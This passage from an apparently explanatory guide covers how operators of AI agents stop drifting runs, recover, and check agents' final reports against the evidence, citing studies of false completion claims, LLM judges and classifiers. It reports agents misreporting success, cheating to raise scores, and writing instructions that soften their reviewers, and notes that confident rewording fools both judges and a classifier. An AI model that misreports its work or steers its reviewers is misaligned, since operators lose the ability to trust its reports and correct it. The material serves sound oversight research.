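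Drift is also more likely to start at some steps than at others. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run. By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of failure. If an operator had first looked at step 20, the agent would often have been unable to recover by itself, but the operator could still have stopped it.

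The models in that study date from 2025, and people chose the decisive error in hindsight, so the exact steps won't apply everywhere. But they are a good reason to make the first check early, soon after the agent has decided what the task means and before it builds anything. The formula also counts only wasted steps, so the operator needs a separate check before the agent sends an email, makes a payment or deletes something, even if no check is due.

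### Stopping the run and recovering

A warning sign is a reason to check the run, but not always a reason to stop it. If the doubtful claim is easy to test, the operator can pause the agent, test the claim, and let the run continue if it is true. The operator should stop the run if the claim is false and later work depends on it, or if nobody can test the claim before the agent does something irreversible.

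When stopping a run, the operator should also stop any subagents and background programs, then save the trajectory and a copy of the current files. Restoring an earlier version first can destroy the evidence of where the drift began.

Next, the operator returns to the last state that something outside the agent verified, such as a saved version of the code that passed the operator's own tests. The agent's own report isn't enough, as Gemini's incomplete revert in the astropy run showed. Restoring files doesn't recall emails or cancel payments, so the operator also has to list anything the agent already sent or changed elsewhere.

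Dubey tested a version of this step. Simple programs checked whether an agent's total matched the tool results it had received and whether it had made all the required tool calls. If a check failed, the harness took the agent back to its last step of gathering facts and let it continue from there. In 55 runs that had gone wrong, the result depended on what the harness told the agent:

| What the agent received after going back | Runs that recovered |
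|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, with the figures | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without figures | 45% |

After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, only the last method was clearly better than going back without a message. It raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and didn't break any correct run. This is good evidence that going back can work when the operator can say what failed. But the tasks were small and many of the errors were in arithmetic, so a wrong assumption about the user's data may be harder to repair.

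The operator then restates the task, preferably in one message that includes the original request, the definition of done and the check that the last attempt did not pass. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, models did worse when the details arrived over several turns, which gives some support for using a single message.

The new attempt should start with a clean context, because models can inherit drift from an earlier record, and it should include only facts that somebody has checked. At the tennis club, the agent could keep that 61 members have status B and that most of them have no email address, since both facts come from the file. It should drop the claim that B means unpaid, along with the letters and the tracking spreadsheet. These remain in the saved trajectory in case some part is useful later. Indirect evidence supports this step too. Feng and colleagues rescued nearly half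 of the failed runs they edited by correcting false statements, although those agents kept the earlier part of their context.

The last decision is whether to restart, narrow the task or abandon it. A restart makes sense if the missing fact is now available, for example because the secretary has pointed the agent to the bank statement. If only part of the task is possible, the operator can narrow it, for example to emailing the unpaid members who have an address and listing the others. If the obstacle is still there, another attempt will probably hit it again. In Dubey's live tests, going back repaired four of five runs in which the goal had suddenly changed, but it didn't help when a tool was broken, because the agent got the same bad result again.

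No experiment compares these three choices, but arithmetic can help. Suppose a restart would take 40 steps, and doing the job by hand would take the operator as much effort as 100 steps. The restart is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. The steps the failed run has already used don't affect this calculation. If a restart fails at the same point as the first attempt, the operator should lower the estimated chance of success before trying again.

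## Checking the final report against the work

When a run finishes, the operator has to decide whether to accept the agent's report. Claims of completion are often false. For *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle long cases for patients, two reviewers labelled the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome. On the robot tasks in *RUIBench* (2026), 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

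An operator with thousands of runs needs a program to pick out the suspicious reports, which is much harder than checking one important report by hand.

### How to check one report

The operator first splits the report into claims that can be true or false separately. "I wrote a reminder to each unpaid member" contains at least two such claims, because an agent can write a well-written reminder and address it to the wrong person.

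Next, the operator writes down what evidence each claim needs, ideally before opening the trajectory, because someone who reads the agent's account first may accept whatever evidence it contains. The operator then looks for that evidence in the tool results. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust an agent's claims, has useful labels for this step. Evidence can support or undermine a claim. A claim without the evidence it needs is unverified, which doesn't mean it's false.

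The tennis club agent's report would come out like this:

| Claim in the report | Evidence it needs | What the tool results contain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent identified the unpaid members | A record of who has paid | A column of As and Bs | Unverified |
| It resolved the missing contact details | An email address for each person | No new email addresses | Undermined |
| Reminders for all 61 are ready to print | 61 finished letters | 61 finished letters | Supported |

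After that, the operator tests the result without relying on the agent. The secretary could pick five of the 61 names at random and look for them on the bank statement. A sample this small will probably expose a wrong rule that affects many names, but it can easily miss a few wrong entries. If 30 of the 61 had paid, she would find at least one of them 97% of the time, but if only six had paid, she would miss them all 58% of the time.

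The check also has to test what the report claims. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, reports that agents often verify that a file exists or a command succeeded without checking whether the contents are right. In an analysis of 23 tasks from *RUIBench*, a fresh model that saw the final images detected 70.2% of Claude Code's failures and 80.9% of Codex's. Reporting failed actions was less useful. It lowered the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Such reports miss actions that run as commanded but don't achieve their purpose, such as a gripper closing without picking anything up.

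Finally, the operator rereads the original request and lists anything in it that the report doesn't mention. At the tennis club, the report leaves out the emails. In *DevicesWorld*, an agent might finish the main spreadsheet but never send the text message the user also wanted. Checking the claims in the report can't reveal this, because none of them is about the message.

### Why the log has to be complete

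The operator can find evidence only if the harness recorded it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two open-source systems that automate scientific research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. One test examined how the systems choose among 20 benchmark datasets when evaluating their methods. Agent Laboratory favoured datasets near the top of the list, with a selection rate for the first four of 82.4% under one prompt and 79.6% under another.

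A reader couldn't learn this from a finished paper, because every result could be accurate even if the paper never mentioned that the system had 20 datasets to choose from or that their order had influenced the choice. The study also tested for post-hoc selection bias, which arises when a researcher tries many things and reports the one that worked best. To detect that, a reader needs the runs that the report leaves out. A log of only the steps behind the final result isn't enough, because it leaves out the same runs.

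### Linking each claim to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that does part of the hand check. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the full transcript of the session. It also lists any entries it doesn't recognise, so that a reviewer knows where the record may have gaps. A language model then groups the entries into units of work, such as a command and its output, and links them. For example, it might link a command to the chart it produced, and the chart to a claim it supports in the final report. A reviewer can start from the claim and follow the links back to the original entries.

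Kim and colleagues demonstrate the program on two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and its first script failed because a package it needed wasn't installed. The links led from the final report back through the charts and tables to the failed script, the repair and the successful rerun.

In the other session, the agent had to add a function that finds the shortest path through a given series of points to NetworkX, a Python library for networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library treats missing points, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. Its final status mentioned one passing run, but the links showed which test covered which behaviour. This is useful because a user can't tell from "the tests pass" what the tests cover.

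These demonstrations don't show that the program helps people catch false reports, because Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures and no trial with reviewers. The links are also a model's interpretation, so a link marking a chart as support for a claim may itself be an unchecked guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that links can be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original entries visible. A reviewer should open the entry behind any link that matters.

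*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) measures the accuracy of a similar method, though on fact-checking rather than agent runs. An agent was given 2,335 claims with evidence for each and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was missing, mixed or contradictory (88.5%), but also 295 of the 900 supported claims (32.8%). Following up every flag would catch most of the problems, but would also mean rechecking about a third of the supported claims.

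### Search answers that happen to be right

The same approach works for a question with several conditions, since each condition is a claim about the answer. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave web-search agents 215 questions, each with at least three conditions. A language model then read each run and recorded, for every condition, whether the search results supported it, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent treated it as satisfied. A final answer counted as underverified if any condition lacked support. People who checked a sample of these judgements confirmed 93% of them.

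The share of underverified answers ranged from 52.1% for Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, to 94.9% for ASearcher. For Tongyi DeepResearch, 19.1% of answers were correct but underverified. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, which most studies of agent errors miss. Others may have come from the model's memory, which didn't count as evidence because only search results did. Either way, the user can't tell such an answer from a wrong one without doing the missing search.

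Ko and colleagues call the failure illusory completion and found four ways it happens:

- The agent asserts that a condition holds without any evidence, which is an unchecked guess.
- The agent overlooks a search result that refutes its answer.
- The agent repeats searches that turn up nothing new, then answers anyway.
- The agent stops without ever considering one of the conditions.

More training changed the mix of failures. Tongyi DeepResearch ignored a condition in 33% of runs, compared with 55% for a basic search agent built on the model gpt-oss-20b. But it asserted a condition without evidence in 20% of runs, compared with 7% for the basic agent. It seems to have learned to address more of the conditions without learning to verify them all.

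Ko and colleagues then showed agents a list, updated after each step, of which conditions the evidence had settled. For a basic agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent search for longer reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but accuracy only reached 41.3% and the runs took about 27 more turns. The list hardly helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose share of underverified answers fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

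In the most successful case, the same model kept the list and graded the runs, so the drop in underverified answers may partly reflect consistency between its list and its grades. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence because GPT-5 judged accuracy separately.

### How often an agent's claim of success is false

A company whose agents serve thousands of customers can't check every report by hand. Advani studied whether a program could find the false successes. The main data are 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents used eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. After each run, a program compared the final database with the state the task required. By that test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

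Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each agent's last message for stock phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of a problem. A run was a false success if the message only claimed success, an honest failure if it only admitted a problem, and ambiguous if it did both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

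The phrases can't show that a particular claim was false. An agent that truthfully confirmed a cancellation but got the refund wrong could count as a false success. But some of the ambiguous messages may also have misled the customer.

The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The last column here assumes that agents claimed success in every run that really succeeded:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Share of all runs | Share of success claims |
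|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% | 11% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% | 12% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 35.6% | 6.2% | 7% |

For a customer who has just read a closing message that reports success, the chance that the message is false is about 7% (last column), not 35.6%. The telephone company's rate may be so low because the simulated customer could check the result independently. But it is the only domain where the customer could do this, and it had just 15 false successes, so something else about its tasks could be the reason.

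False successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

Advani's second set of data comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. Its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs by two types of agent that sometimes wrote "fail", 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes. The same agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success claims were false, ten times the rate in customer service. They used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old and failed most of these tasks. The figure is therefore a poor guide to current agents,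 but it shows that a success claim is weak evidence when the agent usually fails.

### Why the model judges missed them

The usual way to monitor many runs is to have a language model read each one and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on a sample of customer-service runs. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating for that verdict, and Advani converted these into a suspicion score.

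AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate two groups. If you pick one false success and one true success at random, the AUROC is the chance that the false success has the higher suspicion score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the agent's last message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen. Detailed checklists and step-by-step instructions didn't solve the problem either.

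The main reason was that the judges gave credit for confident language. The three judges that Advani examined for this scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion when the wording claimed success than when it admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. When both runs had failed, judges usually rated the one reported as a failure as the clearer failure. A developer who used such a judge to grade agents in training would reward false reports.

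Advani's judges could read only the transcript, not the database. The model in the *RUIBench* analysis saw the final state and detected most failures, though its false alarm rate isn't known. Advani's judges, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old, and newer models may be harder to fool.

### What simple classifiers can do

Advani also trained much simpler programs. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that weren't in the training data, and took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

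By default, a judge treats a confident closing message as a sign that the job is done, but a classifier trained on known outcomes can learn that, in this domain, certain wording announcing a refund often appears when no refund was made. The labels could explain part of the classifier's success, because a failed run counted as a false success only if its last message contained the stock phrases. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most important trigger terms, which changed the AUROC by 0.001. A classifier without access to the last message did almost as well as one given only that message.

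However, the classifier learns the vocabulary of one business. When trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, it scored no higher than 0.71. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the best version scored between 0.79 and 0.83. An operator therefore has to check a few hundred runs by some other method before the classifier is useful in a new domain. Rewording can also fool it. When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures in a confident style, the classifier's label changed for 10 of them.

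On AppWorld, where the classifier read the sequence of actions instead of words, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen tasks. False successes tended to be runs in which the agent only looked things up and then claimed to have finished. But the AUROC measures how well the classifier separated false successes from honest failures, which an operator can already tell apart because the agent writes "fail" in the honest cases. The AppWorld test didn't cover the harder job of separating false successes from true ones.

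The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld, 0.54, is misleading for the same reason. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in the sample had failed. A perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5. The customer-service results are therefore the better comparison between judges and classifiers.

### What a low base rate does to an alarm

When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. Suppose an operator has 1,000 success claims, of which 70 are false. The classifier flags 100 claims and catches 50 of the 70. The other 50 flags are false alarms, about 5% of the 930 true claims. Of the 900 claims it doesn't flag, 20 are false.

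More generally, if a share b of success claims is false, and the classifier flags a share r of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, the chance that a flag is correct is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With r at 0.72 and f at 0.053, the result depends mostly on b:

| Share of success claims that are false | False claims caught per 1,000 | True claims flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a flag is correct |
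|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, as at the telephone company | 3 | 53 | 5% |
| 7%, as in tau2-bench overall | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 32%, as in *BABA-Bench* | 230 | 36 | 86% |

An alarm that works very well for an agent that often makes false claims is nearly useless for one that rarely does, so it becomes less useful as the agent improves. If 7% of claims were false, the method that Chen and colleagues tested would flag 62 of the 70 false claims in every 1,000, along with 305 true ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. In practice, the rates at which it flags false and true claims would also vary by domain.

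Advani reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same number of flags. That comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. At a 45% rate, flagging 10% of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes, and the judge caught 13%.

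The classifier's 72% may also be too high. It fits an AUROC of about 0.9, not 0.83, so the test probably included tasks that the classifier had seen in training. It would probably catch fewer false successes on new tasks.

### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Someone has to examine the flagged runs, and a second agent is cheaper than a person. In the Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt found that a reviewing agent gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. He didn't count how often reviewers were fooled.

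In one case, Greenblatt had several agents work separately on improving a score, then asked another agent to describe their approaches and merge them. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging agent didn't flag this clearly, and Greenblatt wasted time combining and tuning the results. When he asked about cheating, the agent immediately said there had been some.

Another agent built a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one step. The agent didn't mention this flaw when it was asked to show some of the data and presented a neatly formatted sample, but it pointed the flaw out immediately when asked whether it noticed any issues.

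Greenblatt also saw agents give their own reviewers instructions that led to softer reviews. An operator should therefore write the reviewer's instructions and name the specific problem to look for. Advani's results suggest that withholding the agent's write-up also helps, but only a little. Removing the last message improved four of the five judges and made one slightly worse, and no judge gained more than 0.08. A reviewer that can open the files or query the database has better evidence than one that only reads the transcript, even with the write-up removed.

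The operator can also ask the agent whether it completed all the instructions, since the agents Greenblatt asked typically admitted when they hadn't. A "yes" is much weaker evidence than a "no", because the models in the study of progress reports repeated their false claims when asked.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain signs of a false report that don't appear in its words. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used these numbers to predict when an agent would claim to have done something it hadn't. They combined Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks with similar tasks that could be completed. Three small open-weight models attempted the tasks, producing 3,210 usable runs. In 940 of these, the report falsely implied success.

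Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the first step, the last few steps and the final report. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best judge. Their judges did much better than Advani's judges, perhaps because a broken tool leaves an obvious error in the transcript.

The classifier may partly be detecting the broken tools. Every false report came from a task with a built-in obstacle, but the honest reports included successful runs on tasks without one, so a classifier that detected only these obstacles would do better than chance. A stricter test would compare false reports with honest admissions of failure on the same impossible tasks.

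The classifier also works during a run. When the estimated risk rose above 50%, the harness told the agent to check whether its evidence supported its progress and to disclose any failed tool or substitute source. It repeated the check before the agent sent its final report. People then labelled the reports:

| Setup | False reports, Qwen3-8B | False reports, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 73.6% | 57.9% |
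| Instructions to report failures and limitations | 33.1% | 37.7% |
| Neutral instructions, with the classifier and checks | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Instructions to report failures, with the classifier and checks | 9.8% | 14.0% |

These are large improvements, but it isn't clear how much the classifier contributed, because the main comparisons don't include an agent that received the same checks in every run regardless of estimated risk. Xu and colleagues also leave out the opposite error, in which an agent completes the task but doesn't say so. Repeatedly prompting an agent to doubt its work could make that error more common.

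The method requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.
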